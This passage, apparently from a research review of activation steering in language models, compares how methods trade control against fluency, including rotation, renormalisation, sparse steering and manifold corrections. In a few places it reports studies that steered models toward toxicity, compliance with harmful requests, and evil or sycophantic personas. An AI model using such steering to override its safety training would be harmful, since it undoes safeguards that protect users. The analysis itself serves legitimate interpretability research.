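| Target score γ | β = 0.9 | β = 1.0 | β = 1.1 | β = 1.2 |
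|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.12 |
| 0.3 | 1.76 | 1.71 | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| 0.5 | 9.82 | 7.98 | 6.88 | 6.21 |
| 0.7 | 262.5 | 151.8 | 107.2 | 83.5 |

At γ = 0.7, making the states 20% longer (β = 1.2) lowered perplexity by a factor of about 1.8. β = 1.2 was the best of the four settings in every comparison. The extra length did not weaken control on average, as the mean gain on the steering tasks (more positive reviews, for example) was 3.5 percentage points at β = 1 and 4.8 at β = 1.2.

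But a perplexity 83.5 times the normal value still means the model has almost stopped predicting English. Lowering the target from 0.7 to 0.5 without changing the length cut the perplexity ratio from 151.8 to 8.0, a factor of 19, and raised the task gain to 6.7 points. So in this experiment, the change of direction caused most of the harm, and extra length removed some of it. If a steered model writes nonsense, turning its hidden states less should help more than making them longer.

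The worst cases dominate the averages. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama model at γ = 0.7, the ratio was 453 at β = 1 and 282 at β = 1.2. The researchers also tested only one layer per model, so the benefit of extra length may differ at other layers.

Dang and Ngo (2026) reached the opposite conclusion in *Selective Steering*. They reported that a rotation that strictly preserves length kept text from collapsing in small models where *Angular Steering* made it collapse. Contrary to their argument, the formula printed in *Angular Steering* also preserves length, because it replaces the part of the state in the fixed plane with another of the same length. Dang and Ngo also steered only selected layers and turned states by a set angle instead of to a set angle, and either change may explain their better results.

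### What happens to the rest of the state

In another test, the researchers kept the length and the concept score fixed and turned only the rest of the state, along w. A turn of 0.2 radians, or about 11 degrees, raised perplexity by 22 or 23%, depending on which way the state was turned, and lowered MMLU accuracy by a little over 1 point. Neither extra length nor a higher concept score can explain this damage.

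The choice of direction mattered too:

| Direction of the turn | −0.2 radians | +0.2 radians |
|---|---|---|
| Random | +15% | +21% |
| Concept from another dataset | +20% | +23% |
| Principal component | +43% | +32% |

Turning the hidden state along a principal component did more damage than turning it by the same amount in a random direction. This counts against the idea that steering harms text by making hidden states improbable, because natural states vary most along principal components, so a turn along them should leave the state less unusual. The result is what we would expect if the harm comes from overwriting what the prompt contributed, since directions in which natural states vary a lot probably carry more of that information. The evidence is slight, because the researchers tried only two random directions and two principal components.

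### Why would extra length help?

The researchers suggest that a longer hidden state can hold more information. At a fixed length, a strong concept leaves less room for the other information the model needs to write fluently.

Normalisation makes this claim hard to accept as stated. At γ = 0.7, the lengths of the concept part and the remaining part are in the ratio 0.7 to 0.71, whatever β is. RMSNorm then removes the overall length, so attention in the next layer receives the same input at β = 1 and β = 1.2, and the longer state gives it no extra information about the prompt.

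What does change is the balance between the steered state and the updates that later layers add to it. Let s be the steered state at β = 1 and u the next update. Since u doesn't depend on β, the sum after that update is

βs + u = β · (s + u/β)

The next normalisation removes the factor in front, and the same step applies to every later update. Making the states 20% longer at every position is therefore equivalent to leaving them alone and shrinking all later updates to 1/1.2, or 83%, of their size. For example, an update of length 5 at right angles to a state of length 10 turns the state by 27 degrees, but the same update turns a state of length 12 by only 23 degrees.

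This suggests another explanation for the results. When steering has turned the hidden states so far that the later layers compute bad updates, giving those updates less weight improves the model's predictions. When steering is weak and the updates are still useful, giving them less weight should do slight harm. The perplexities fit this explanation, since extra length helped at γ = 0.7 and hurt at γ = 0.1, though only by a tiny amount. The word "capacity" still works if it means a longer state's greater resistance to being changed by later layers. This doesn't explain why the updates are bad. The later layers may process unnatural states poorly, or they may receive too little of the prompt.

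### Renormalising mattered in only one of the two pairs

Renormalising barely changed the results of fixed addition, which should also have got worse if length matters. At every target, fixed and renormalised addition had similar perplexity and control, while matched addition and matched rotation differed greatly at high targets. The researchers conclude that how the concept scores vary from token to token is an important part of the effect. They support this with a third comparison, in which fixed rotation had much higher perplexity than renormalised addition at high targets, although both preserve length.

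That conclusion doesn't say which tokens are responsible, but the first token is a good candidate. In Llama and Qwen models it is an attention sink, a position to which later tokens pay a lot of attention whatever it contains, and its hidden state is far longer than the others. Take an ordinary state of length 10 and a first-token state of length 100, both at right angles to the steering direction:

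| | Ordinary token | First token |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed addition, α = 9.8: concept score | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Fixed addition, α = 9.8: norm ratio | 1.40 | 1.00 |
| Matched addition, γ = 0.7: α needed | 9.8 | 98 |
| Matched addition, γ = 0.7: norm ratio | 1.40 | 1.40 |

Fixed addition barely moves the first token's hidden state, with or without renormalising. The matched methods turn it as far as any other token's, and fixed rotation also turns it by a large angle. If the researchers steered the first token when they measured perplexity, these three methods may have disrupted attention at every later position. Later layers would then compute bad updates, and it would matter a great deal how much weight those updates get, which depends on the hidden state's length. Fixed addition leaves the first token intact as an attention sink, so the updates are probably better and their weight would matter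 less.

This explanation would account for all three comparisons, but nobody has tested it. Repeating the experiment without steering the first token would test it. If the explanation is right, the gap between matched addition and matched rotation should shrink, and fixed rotation should do about as well as renormalised addition.

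## What do trade-off curves between control and text quality show?

In the comparison of matched addition with matched rotation, both methods brought the hidden states to the same concept score, so any difference in perplexity had to come from something other than that score. Most users care about the text rather than concept scores, and the same approach works for text. A researcher generates text at several steering strengths, scores each batch for control (how well it expresses the target concept) and for quality, and plots one score against the other, with one point per strength. Joining the points in order of strength gives a trade-off curve.

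### Reading a curve

In this example, which uses invented numbers, methods A and B are both meant to make a model's answers cheerful. Control is the percentage of answers that a judge calls cheerful, and quality is a coherence rating out of 100.

| α | A: control | A: quality | B: control | B: quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 95 | 10 | 95 |
| 1 | 30 | 94 | 15 | 94 |
| 2 | 60 | 90 | 25 | 93 |
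| 3 | 80 | 75 | 40 | 90 |
| 4 | 70 | 40 | 60 | 80 |

A is the better method whether the two are compared at equal quality or at equal control. At a quality of 90, A reaches 60% control and B reaches 40%. At 60% control, A's quality is 90 and B's is 80. Comparing them at the same α makes B look gentler, but only because the same α has less effect with B. At α = 3, B's quality is 90 and A's is 75, but B has made only half as many answers cheerful.

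A gives more control and better text at α = 3 than at α = 4, so there is no reason to use α = 4. The Pareto frontier is the set of points that no other point beats on both scores, and here it consists of A's first four points.

A trade-off curve plots control against text quality, without showing the steering strength α. Doubling the length of a steering vector halves every α needed without changing the curve, so we can use the curve to compare methods that measure strength in different units. Raising α only moves a method along its curve, so an improvement has to raise the curve itself. Luo and colleagues aim to do this with their generative model of hidden states.

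Many papers either plot control and quality separately against α, which leaves readers to match the two curves, or combine the two measures into one number. Soo, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Steering of Large Language Models with Feature Guided Activation Additions*, multiply a behaviour score by a coherence score, both between 0 and 1. The product is therefore the same for a text that shows the behaviour strongly but is only half coherent (0.9 × 0.5) as for a fluent text that only half shows the behaviour (0.5 × 0.9).

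### Choosing the strength after the test

A trade-off curve has many points, but a results table usually shows one per method, and researchers tend to report the best. This favours methods with more settings to choose from. Suppose ten steering strengths all have a true score of 60, and measurement error has a standard deviation of 3. The best of the ten measurements will average about 64.6, and the best of a hundred would average about 67.5. A written prompt with only one setting will average 60, so steering will look several points better even if the two are equally good. The effect is smaller on real curves, where most strengths are clearly worse than the best one. Researchers can avoid this bias by choosing the strength on one set of prompts and reporting the score on another.

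Morise's *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) partly avoids these problems. The method records how often each sparse-autoencoder feature is active on a target set of texts, then builds a steering vector that should make the model's feature frequencies match those more closely. Morise tested it by having a model write one question about a debate topic. There were seven kinds of question, such as questions about causes or evidence, and the prompt didn't specify which to write, so the steering vector had to produce the intended kind. Control is the share of questions that a judge assigned to the intended kind, and quality is a rating from 0 to 5 for fluency and being a proper question.

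For each method, Morise reports the highest control among settings with a quality of at least 4.5 on Llama-3.1-8B and 4.9 on Gemma-2-9B. For questions about causes, steering Llama achieved a control of about 0.7 at best, but only 0.44 among settings that met the quality minimum. A written instruction achieved 0.855 with a quality of 4.77.

The common minimum makes the comparison between steering methods fairer, but the comparison with prompting is still biased towards steering. On Gemma, Morise tried 34 combinations of steering settings (17 coefficients, each with two settings of a limit on feature selection) but only one written instruction. Morise apparently picked the best combination on the same 200 topics used for the reported scores.

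Averaging over all strengths has the opposite effect. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama-3.1-8B toward 50 behaviours and compared the results with prompting. Coherence averaged 49 out of 100 under steering and about 88 under prompting. But these are averages over all trials. If the trials include the whole range of strengths up to 20, where coherence approaches zero, the low average doesn't represent what a user would get from a well-chosen strength. (The rise and fall of persona expression described earlier from *What Can We Actually Steer?* matches this paper so closely that the two probably report the same experiment, so they shouldn't count as independent evidence.)

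### Why control levels off while the cost keeps rising

As steering strength α increases, control usually rises slowly at first, then quickly, and then levels off. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) explain this shape in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. They asked Llama-3.1-8B whether it would say certain statements, half of them typical of a persona such as a narcissist, and recorded the probability p of the answer that fits the persona. Steering with a difference of means shifted the log-odds of that answer, ln[p / (1 − p)], roughly in proportion to α, which gives p an S-shaped curve. The proportionality held for α from −3 to 3 with psychopathic, narcissistic and Machiavellian personas, and from −1.5 to 1.5 with two nihilistic ones, but broke down at much larger strengths.

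A straight line in log-odds is an S-shaped curve in probability. Xu and colleagues found that preference log-odds for longer answers also began as a nearly straight line, which supports the linear rule.

The cost in text quality follows a different rule. In the simplified model of Taimeskhanov and colleagues, the extra loss grows with the square of α while α is small. We can combine the two rules using invented constants, with log-odds of −3 + 2α and an extra loss of 0.05α² nats per token:

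| α | Control | Perplexity ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 27% | 1.05 |
| 2 | 73% | 1.22 |
| 3 | 95% | 1.57 |
| 4 | 99% | 2.23 |

Raising the steering strength α from 1 to 2 adds 46 points of control and increases perplexity by 16%. Raising it from 3 to 4 adds only 4 points and increases perplexity by 42%. On a plot of quality against control, quality therefore seems to hold steady and then drop suddenly once control is nearly complete. Neither the rule for control nor the rule for perplexity includes a boundary between natural and unnatural hidden states, so a sharp bend in the curve isn't evidence by itself that steering has crossed one.

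As steering gets stronger, control often rises and then falls, rather than leveling off as these rules predict. Hao, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering*, had two Llama 3 models answer multiple-choice questions about traits such as power-seeking. The share of answers that matched the target trait rose up to a strength of about 2 in the 8-billion-parameter model and about 6 in the 70-billion-parameter one, then dropped as the models began to produce gibberish with no usable answer.

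### Where quality begins to fall

Soo and colleagues plotted the loss of fluency over a very wide range of steering strengths. They steered Gemma-2-2B at layer 12 with four kinds of vector: a difference of means, the direction of a single sparse-autoencoder feature, a vector computed to activate one such feature, and their own vector, which targets many features at once. They scaled every vector to length one. To measure fixed-text perplexity, they used 100 web documents, strengths from 0 to 300, and vectors for nine targets such as anger, London and weddings.

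Perplexity began to rise steeply at a strength of around 40 with all four kinds of vector. Scores on MMLU and its harder version, MMLU-Pro, stayed near normal below 50, fell sharply between 50 and 150, and then approached zero. Guessing would score higher than that, so the model had probably stopped giving valid answers at the highest strengths. Soo and colleagues saw slightly better MMLU-Pro scores at low strengths and suggest that a little noise may help the model, but the test used only ten questions per subject, so the improvement could be chance.

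The shared threshold fits the idea that damage depends on the length of the displacement, because the vectors were equally long but pointed in different directions. Direction still had some effect, since below 40 the single-feature vectors already raised perplexity noticeably, while the other three kinds hardly changed it.

In a tutoring experiment, control came close to its peak before quality fell. In *PIVOT*, Fawzi, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained vectors that make Qwen3.5-9B respond to a student with one of seven teaching moves, such as giving a hint or asking the student to explain a step. They added the vectors at 12 layers and had judges check each reply for the intended move, relevance and fluency. Control was highest at steering strengths (α) between 1 and 2. Relevance and fluency stayed near their unsteered levels at moderate strengths and dropped sharply above 2. This range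 partly results from the training, because Fawzi and colleagues optimised the vectors at a strength of 1 and used only relevant and fluent replies as positive examples.

Perplexity can also get worse at strengths where the text is fine. Hao and colleagues measured how well a steered Llama 3 8B predicted answers that the unsteered model had written. A strength of 1 already worsened perplexity on almost all the topics they tested, and they conclude that steering harms the model. But any change to the model's output distribution makes the unsteered model's answers less probable on average, so the result shows that steering changed what the model would write, not that the new text was worse.

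### Invented facts come before broken sentences

Summaries allow a stricter test of quality because a reader can check them against a source. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2026) steered 13 models as they summarised chats, news articles and scientific papers. They built difference-of-means vectors for sentiment, topic, readability and toxicity, applied them at strengths from −5 to 5, and measured perplexity, repetition and similarity to reference summaries.

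In every model, quality fell substantially at strengths beyond 2 in either direction. First, the summaries included invented facts that suited the target, such as good news that wasn't in the article. At higher strengths, they repeated words associated with the target. A summary with invented good news can be fluent, so measuring only fluency would place the start of the damage at too high a strength.

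Braun and colleagues also combined steering with a written instruction asking for the same property. With the instruction, Gemma 3 12B reached an average sentiment of about ±0.5, on a scale from −1 to 1, at a steering strength of ±0.5. Steering alone needed a strength of about ±1.5 for a similar shift. Because the combination needed less steering and instructions alone hardly affected quality, it probably has the better trade-off curve at moderate strengths. On a Qwen model at strengths beyond 1, the combination lowered quality more than steering alone did at the same strength, but it also gave more control.

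Skipping tokens whose hidden states had already moved past the average example of the target reduced the damage to the text, but it also weakened control. On news summaries from Gemma 3 4B, for example, the sentiment effect was 0.12 smaller than with steering at every token. Lowering α would also reduce both damage and control, so we can't tell from this result whether skipping tokens improves the trade-off curve or only moves the model back along it.

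### Some targets cost more than others

Toxicity had the worst trade-off in the summarisation study. In Llama 3 8B, text quality dropped substantially above a steering strength of 1, but toxic language appeared only from a strength of about 2. Braun and colleagues attribute this to safety training, which taught the model to avoid such text. But when they combined steering with instructions, a smaller Llama model wrote toxic summaries at moderate strengths without a complete breakdown in quality.

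In the question-writing experiment, Llama's quality also began to fall at smaller coefficients for questions about causes and questions about evidence than for the other kinds. Morise suggests that the unsteered model rarely writes these kinds, so steering has to push it farther from its natural distribution. But the damage can't come from the kind of question alone, because Gemma usually wrote the intended kind and its minimum quality was higher than Llama's. When Morise steered Gemma toward questions about causes, it wrote them in 95% of cases at layer 20 and in all cases at layer 31. For questions about evidence, the figures were 76% and more than 99%.

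The best strength varied among the teaching moves as well. Fawzi and colleagues applied their vectors to a version of the same model without chat training, using 1.0 for hints, 2.5 for questions about the student's confidence or confusion, and 1.5 for the other moves. At these settings, three of the moves came out as follows:

| Move | α | Intended move | Relevant | Fluent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
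| Hint | 1.0 | 64% | 98% | 99% |
| Feedback | 1.5 | 86% | 68% | 87% |
| Question about confidence or confusion | 2.5 | 99% | 99% | 100% |

In the original model, average text quality fell sharply at strengths above 2, but here the move with the highest strength produced the best text. If a researcher used the average curve to choose one strength for all seven moves, questions about confidence would be steered more weakly than necessary to preserve text quality.

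Bas and Novak tested which types of behaviour are easiest to steer, but their results conflict. In their strength curves, personas such as pirates scored higher than personality traits such as extraversion. In their comparison with prompting, steering scored 91 out of 100 on personality traits and only 67 on personas. They conclude that steering works for dispositions but can't supply knowledge, such as the biography of Marie Curie. That is plausible, and steering did poorly on public figures in both analyses, but the evidence on personas is unclear.

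### Are larger models more resistant?

Hao et al. and Braun et al. both conclude that larger models withstand steering better. Hao et al. had a model rate the coherence of the steered text, and the ratings fell much faster for the 8B model than for the 70B model as steering strength increased. They describe the 70B model's control curve as a horizontally stretched version of the 8B model's, with the same peak height.

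We would see a horizontal stretch if α had different units in the two models. Both vectors were unscaled differences of means, so the same α may move the larger model's hidden states less, relative to their size. If control and quality stretch by the same factor, the two models have the same trade-off curve, and the larger model just needs a higher α to get the same result.

The exam scores point the other way. Hao and colleagues built steering vectors from different numbers of contrasting pairs and measured the change in MMLU scores at a strength of 2:

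| Pairs | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −31% | −60% |
| 5 | +3% | −9% |
| 21 | +2% | −14% |
| 89 | +4% | −8% |

The larger model lost more exam performance at every number of pairs, although a strength of 2 was well below the strength at which control peaked. This contradicts the claim that larger models are generally more resistant, at least on this measure.

Braun and colleagues have better evidence for the claim. They report that, in three model families, steering gave stronger control over larger models and damaged their text less. Differences in units can't explain both results, because a smaller effective displacement would reduce the damage but also weaken control. They suggest that additional layers help the model absorb the intervention, but they didn't test this. Larger models also differ from smaller ones in how well they write without steering.

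Soo and colleagues found that a larger model improved the trade-off for one type of steering vector but worsened it for another. The average product of behaviour and coherence scores rose from 0.22 in Gemma-2-2B to 0.27 in Gemma-2-9B for difference-of-means vectors, but fell from 0.47 to 0.40 for the researchers' own vectors.

### Steering only some of the tokens

A user can steer fewer tokens instead of lowering α. The method in *A Coin Flip Per Token* randomly selects, for each token, whether to add the steering vector. The researchers set α for steering every token, just below the strength at which perplexity and repetition rise sharply. They then kept α fixed as they reduced the share of steered tokens. The three targets were adding fear to neutral text, adding sadness to neutral text, and making text less toxic.

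On Gemma-2-2B, perplexity and the share of repeated 3-grams and 4-grams both rose steadily with the share of steered tokens in the toxicity task. (All runs used a penalty on repeated words, so the repetition rates would probably be higher without it.) Control rose too, but at very different rates for the two tasks in this table:

| Tokens steered | Reduction in toxicity | Gain in fear |
|---|---|---|
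| 11% | 0.122 | 0.012 |
| 29% | 0.193 | 0.055 |
| 49% | 0.237 | 0.108 |
| 71% | 0.252 | 0.165 |
| 87% | 0.263 | 0.251 |

Both columns show changes in a probability that a classifier assigns. Steering about half the tokens gives 90% of the reduction in toxicity that steering 87% of them does, but only 43% of the gain in fear. The toxicity effect had nearly levelled off by the halfway point, while nearly every additional steered token still increased fear.

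The paper concludes that steering every token is largely unnecessary and that steering fewer tokens improves the trade-off. The toxicity results support the first claim, but the main experiments can't confirm the second because they compare sparse and full steering at the same α, where sparse steering is the weaker intervention. A fair test would lower α under full steering until both methods give equal control, then compare text quality.

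Full steering at a lower α might do better in that test. If the effect on behaviour depends on the average displacement per token, and the damage at each token grows with α², then steering half the tokens at α = 2 has the same effect as steering all of them at α = 1, but the average damage is (4 + 0)/2 = 2 instead of 1. Both assumptions are reasonable only for small displacements. At large ones, the damage per token levels off, and the unsteered tokens might help the model recover.

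In both models that the paper tested on fear, the best α, meaning the one that increased fear most while preserving fluency, rose as the share of steered tokens fell. The researchers also found that the average displacement at the steered layer grows with both α and the share of tokens. So a user can partly make up for steering fewer tokens by using a larger α, and vice versa.

The position of the steered tokens may also matter. Another version of the method randomly chooses, once per text, whether to steer the first 32 tokens. With a 90% chance of steering, this version steered 27% of all tokens and reduced toxicity by 0.230, while steering 29% of tokens at random positions reduced it by 0.193. The advantage disappeared at lower chances of steering, but those averages include many unsteered texts, so they don't show much about how well steering the opening works when it happens.

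### Can the contrast texts predict the best strength?

Bas and Novak found almost no relationship, across their 50 behaviours, between the average score for the target behaviour and the separation between the two sets of texts used to build the steering vector. They tested whether a vector gives better control when the hidden states for the two sets, such as vegan and non-vegan answers, are further apart. The correlation was −0.045, so separation accounted for about 0.2% of the variation. A property that did predict how well a vector works would save a lot of testing.

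With only 50 behaviours, the true correlation could still be anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.2, but a strong positive one is very unlikely. A correlation may also be the wrong test. With unscaled vectors, a larger separation means a larger displacement at the same α, which would improve control at low strengths and ruin it at high ones. If the average score covers many strengths, these effects could cancel out. (The paper also describes separation in two ways, as a difference between hidden states and as a difference between the trait scores of the texts, so it isn't certain which one the researchers used.)

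Bas and Novak had more success with the number of examples used to build the vector. For the vegan persona, vectors built from more examples worked best at higher strengths, and it took higher strengths for them to ruin the text. Bas and Novak think averaging over more examples removes noise from the vector. The exam scores above fit this explanation, since vectors from a single pair did by far the most damage. But vectors from more examples were also shorter, so the same α moved the hidden states less, which could again explain part of the difference.

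### Why no strength is safe everywhere

The studies place the start of the damage at very different strengths. The table lists them together with how each one scaled its vectors.

| Source | Model and target | Length of the vector | Quality begins to fall sharply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soo and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B, nine targets | 1 | around 40 |
| *A Coin Flip Per Token* | Gemma-2-2B, three targets | 1 | just above 30 to 35 |
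| *A Coin Flip Per Token* | Llama-3.1-8B, three targets | 1 | just above 2 to 2.5 |
| Braun and colleagues | Llama 3 8B, sentiment | unscaled | above 1.5 |
| Braun and colleagues | Llama 3 8B, toxicity | unscaled | above 1 |
| Fawzi and colleagues | Qwen3.5-9B, seven teaching moves | trained, at 12 layers | above 2 |

The two results for Gemma-2-2B are similar, although they come from different teams using different vectors and measures. A threshold may therefore carry over roughly from one study of a model to another if both scale their vectors to length one, but it doesn't carry over to other models. In *A Coin Flip Per Token*, Gemma took 12 to 18 times as large a displacement as Llama, probably in large part because its hidden states are longer. Llama's hidden states had a mean length of 11.6 at the middle layer that Luo and colleagues measured, so a displacement of 2 to 2.5 at that layer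 would be a relative strength of about 0.2.

Using relative strength would remove some of these differences, but not those that come from the layers or the measure of quality. In the tutoring experiment, for example, Fawzi and colleagues compared steering at 12 layers with steering only at layer 20, and matched the total size of the displacements. Steering at 12 layers produced every intended move more often. But matching the total made the displacement at layer 20 several times as large as a typical one in the 12-layer version, which may have exceeded the best strength for steering at that layer alone. A trade-off curve for each version would show whether steering at more layers is better.

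Prompts make a difference even when everything else is the same. With the same vectors at α = 1.5, Fawzi and colleagues found nearly equal control on two sets of tutoring conversations but very different relevance:

| Conversations | Intended move | Relevant | Fluent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth science | 88% | 96% | 94% |
| School mathematics | 89% | 75% | 88% |

Some of this gap may have been there before steering. Bigelow and colleagues found that the prompt also affects control more directly. Examples of persona-like answers in the prompt shift the log-odds, and this shift adds to the one from steering. If one unit of α adds 2 to the log-odds, a prompt that starts at −1 goes from 27% to 73% with α = 1, but one that starts at −5 goes only from 1% to 5%. According to Bigelow and colleagues, a small increase in α can therefore change the model's behaviour suddenly on one prompt and barely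 affect it on another.

On unfamiliar prompts, steering can lower text quality without improving control. Hao and colleagues tested vectors that worked on multiple-choice questions on more realistic ones, such as whether a leader should centralise decisions in a crisis. As the strength increased, coherence fell, but behaviour did not clearly change in the intended direction. The multiple-choice curve would have led a researcher to expect good control with little loss of quality. To find a usable strength, we need a curve from prompts like those the model will receive, and a measure of quality that covers the errors that matter there, such as invented facts in a summary.

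## Does keeping steered states near natural ones preserve fluency?

Several recent methods try to improve fluency at every level of control by keeping steered states close to ones the model produces naturally. These methods also test the usual explanation that unnatural states cause the loss of fluency. If that explanation is right, making the states more natural should improve the text at the same level of control.

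Even if a correction that makes steered states more natural produces better text at equal control, this doesn't prove that naturalness preserves fluency. The correction may also shorten the displacement, which could itself explain the better text. We therefore have to ask what else each method changes.

### Adding noise and removing it again

Luo and colleagues used GLP, the diffusion model they had trained on a billion natural hidden states, to correct states after steering. They adapted the idea from SDEdit, an image-editing method that covers a crude edit with noise and has a diffusion model turn the result into a realistic picture. For each token, the procedure is:

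1. Add the steering vector to the hidden state as usual.
2. Subtract the mean natural state and divide each entry by its natural standard deviation, which gives the scale GLP works on.
3. Mix the result with Gaussian noise in equal parts (t = 0.5).
4. Run GLP from t = 0.5 down to t = 0 in about 20 small steps, as it does when generating new states.
5. Undo the rescaling and pass the state on to the next layer.

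The starting value of t sets how strongly GLP corrects the state. At t = 0, GLP would leave the state unchanged. At t = 1, it would start from pure noise and generate a random natural state unrelated to the prompt or the concept.

In the largest experiment, Luo and colleagues steered the base version of Llama 8B along 500 sparse-autoencoder directions. They used five user requests per direction and had a judge rate concept and fluency from 0 to 2. The correction improved the trade-off between the two scores. It also improved the trade-off when they steered the chat version toward being evil, sycophantic or prone to hallucination, even though they had trained GLP on the base version. A third experiment found improvements for steering toward both positive and negative sentiment.

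In one example from the sentiment experiment, the model continued the words "Also last year, the government announced plans". With plain steering, it wrote "to build a new 1,000,000,000" and kept adding zeros. With correction, and at a higher strength, it described plans for a 1,000 km railway line. The second continuation is much better English but not noticeably more positive.

### Does the correction just weaken the steering?

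In the persona experiment, corrected text at α = 3 was as fluent as uncorrected text at α = 2. Weaker steering alone can't explain the correction's benefit. If the correction only removed a third of the displacement, the corrected text would also match the uncorrected text at α = 2 in persona strength, and the two trade-off curves would coincide. Luo and colleagues instead found higher persona scores at equal fluency, and the corrected curve also lies above the uncorrected one at equal concept scores.

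The correction probably does weaken the steering, but by different amounts in different directions. If natural states followed a Gaussian distribution and GLP had learned it perfectly, we could calculate the effect. Along a direction in which natural states have standard deviation s, on a scale where the added noise has standard deviation 1, the correction multiplies a displacement by

s / √(s² + 1)

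| Natural standard deviation s | Share of the displacement that remains |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 45% |
| 1 | 71% |
| 3 | 95% |

Suppose a steering vector has two equally long parts, one along a direction with s = 3 and the other along a direction with s = 0.1, and only the first part carries the concept. The correction keeps 95% of the concept and removes nearly all of the second part, so the displacement shrinks by about a third. The trade-off curve improves, as Luo and colleagues found. Under the manifold explanation, it improves because the unnatural part was removed. The rival explanation is that a shorter displacement outweighs less of what the prompt contributed.

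In the Gaussian case, cleaning the steering vector once could give the same benefit as processing every token. Comparing GLP with a vector cleaned this way, at equal concept scores, would show whether adapting the correction to each state, as GLP does, matters.

The calculation also shows that corrected states needn't be natural. A shift of ten standard deviations shrinks to about one along the direction with s = 0.1, but stays at about 9.5 along the direction with s = 3. GLP isn't limited to a single Gaussian, so it may do better or worse. Luo and colleagues compared the texts before and after correction, but not the states' distances from natural ones, so their experiments don't establish how far correction moved the states back toward natural ones.

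Another possibility is that the added noise helps by itself. Strongly steered text often gets stuck in a loop, and a small random change at every token might be enough to break it. Luo and colleagues have good evidence against this as the full explanation. They trained GLPs of different sizes on Llama 1B, and the ones trained with more computing power gave higher scores for both concept and fluency, although all of them added the same amount of noise. Something in what GLP learns must therefore matter. But a better GLP also preserves more of the original state when it removes the noise, so this result doesn't show whether naturalness or preserved information improves the text. (Luo and colleagues name information loss as a limitation and suggest giving GLP access to the clean state.)

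Relevance to the prompt could help separate the two explanations, but the curves show only concept and fluency. One prompt asked the model to solve x³ − 4x² + 6x − 24 = 0 while steering pushed it toward proper nouns and dates. The corrected answer starts with a man who published a "supercomputer equation" in 1983, and the uncorrected answer is a long list of multiple-choice options. Neither solves the equation. The correction made the text more fluent and closer to the concept, but didn't bring it back to the user's question. GLP receives only the steered state, so it can't restore information about the prompt that the state has lost.

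Fluency also remains low after the correction. In the pair of settings that includes this example, it averaged 0.65 out of 2 with correction and 0.56 without.

### Choosing the strength for each token

Vogels and colleagues try to prevent unnatural states instead of repairing them. Their method, In-Distribution Steering, uses the largest α that keeps the steered state inside the boundary described earlier, the 95th percentile of Mahalanobis distance for the target behaviour. They compute this distance on principal components that account for 40% of the variance. Because the squared distance is quadratic in α, a single formula gives the largest allowed α for every token and layer.

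For example, suppose the target distribution is centred at (10, 0), with standard deviations of 2 and 1 along the two axes. The boundary is at a distance of 2, and the steering vector is (5, 0).

| State before steering | α | State after steering |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 2.4 | (14, 0) |
| (9, 0) | 1.0 | (14, 0) |
| (2, 1.2) | 2.24 | (13.2, 1.2) |
| (2, 3) | 1.6 | (10, 3) |

The last state is too far off to the side for the steering vector to bring it inside the boundary, so the method moves it to the nearest point it can reach. All the others end up exactly on the boundary, where they count as in-distribution even though only 5% of natural states lie that far out. The method also skips layers where the steering vector separates the two sets of prompts poorly.

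The researchers compared this with adding the same kind of vector at a fixed strength of 1 or 1.5. Their control score is the share of answers lacking the target behaviour that steering corrects. If 40% of answers show the behaviour without steering and 70% show it with steering, the score is 0.3/0.6 = 0.5. The table shows control and perplexity averaged over the six models, which have 1 to 9 billion parameters.

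| Target behaviour | In-Distribution Steering | Fixed, α = 1 | Fixed, α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making up plausible details | 0.25 / 4.5 | 0.06 / 4.2 | 0.06 / 4.2 |
| Preferring short-term rewards | 0.52 / 3.9 | 0.05 / 3.6 | 0.09 / 3.6 |
| Complying with harmful requests | 0.86 / 5.8 | 0.84 / 5.1 | 0.66 / 5.9 |

Vogels and colleagues conclude that their method offers the best compromise. On the first two behaviours it gave much more control at slightly higher perplexity, but it also steered more strongly. In Gemma-2-2B, its average strength over layers and tokens was 0.21 for made-up details and 0.33 for short-term rewards, compared with 0.08 for the fixed strength of 1. A higher fixed strength might have given as much control, and two strengths are too few to show how control varies with perplexity.

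The adaptive method and a fixed strength of 1 reached nearly equal control only on harmful requests, where the fixed strength had lower perplexity in all six models. The manifold explanation predicts the opposite, that the adaptive method would have lower perplexity when control is equal.

The same task also provides some evidence for adapting the strength. At a fixed strength of 1.5, the average for Gemma-2-2B should be 0.12, the same average that In-Distribution Steering used on this task. The adaptive method corrected 92% of the answers at a perplexity of 7.9, while the fixed one corrected 69% at 8.2. So distributing the same total amount of steering unevenly helped. That could be because the states stayed closer to natural ones, or because tokens that already showed the behaviour got less of a push. Shuffling the same strengths randomly among the tokens could show whether their distribution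 contributes to the gain.

Vogels and colleagues also tested MERA, a 2025 method that sets the steering strength with a linear classifier and has no limit on distance. On harmful requests it ruined the text, which had an average perplexity of 14.5. They attribute this to an average strength that was too high, 0.28 in Gemma-2-2B. But their own method used a higher average strength for short-term rewards, 0.33, and the text stayed fluent. MERA also did about as well as their method on short-term rewards, with a control score of 0.49 and a perplexity of 3.7.

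In Gemma-2-2B, loosening the boundary so that steered states could move farther from natural ones slightly improved control, as we would expect from stronger steering. The ablation results include only control, so they don't show the effect on fluency.

### Curved paths between the days of the week

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) chose concepts whose natural states have a known shape. They asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and recorded the hidden states at layer 28. When they averaged the states for each answer, the seven averages formed a loop in calendar order. They fitted a smooth curve through the averages and used it as the activation manifold.

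Next they replaced the model's hidden state with points along two paths from one day's average to another's. One path followed the curve, and the other was a straight line, which is what adding a difference of means would give. If the days lay evenly on a circle of radius 10, the line from Monday to Thursday would pass within about 2.2 of the centre, far from any day.

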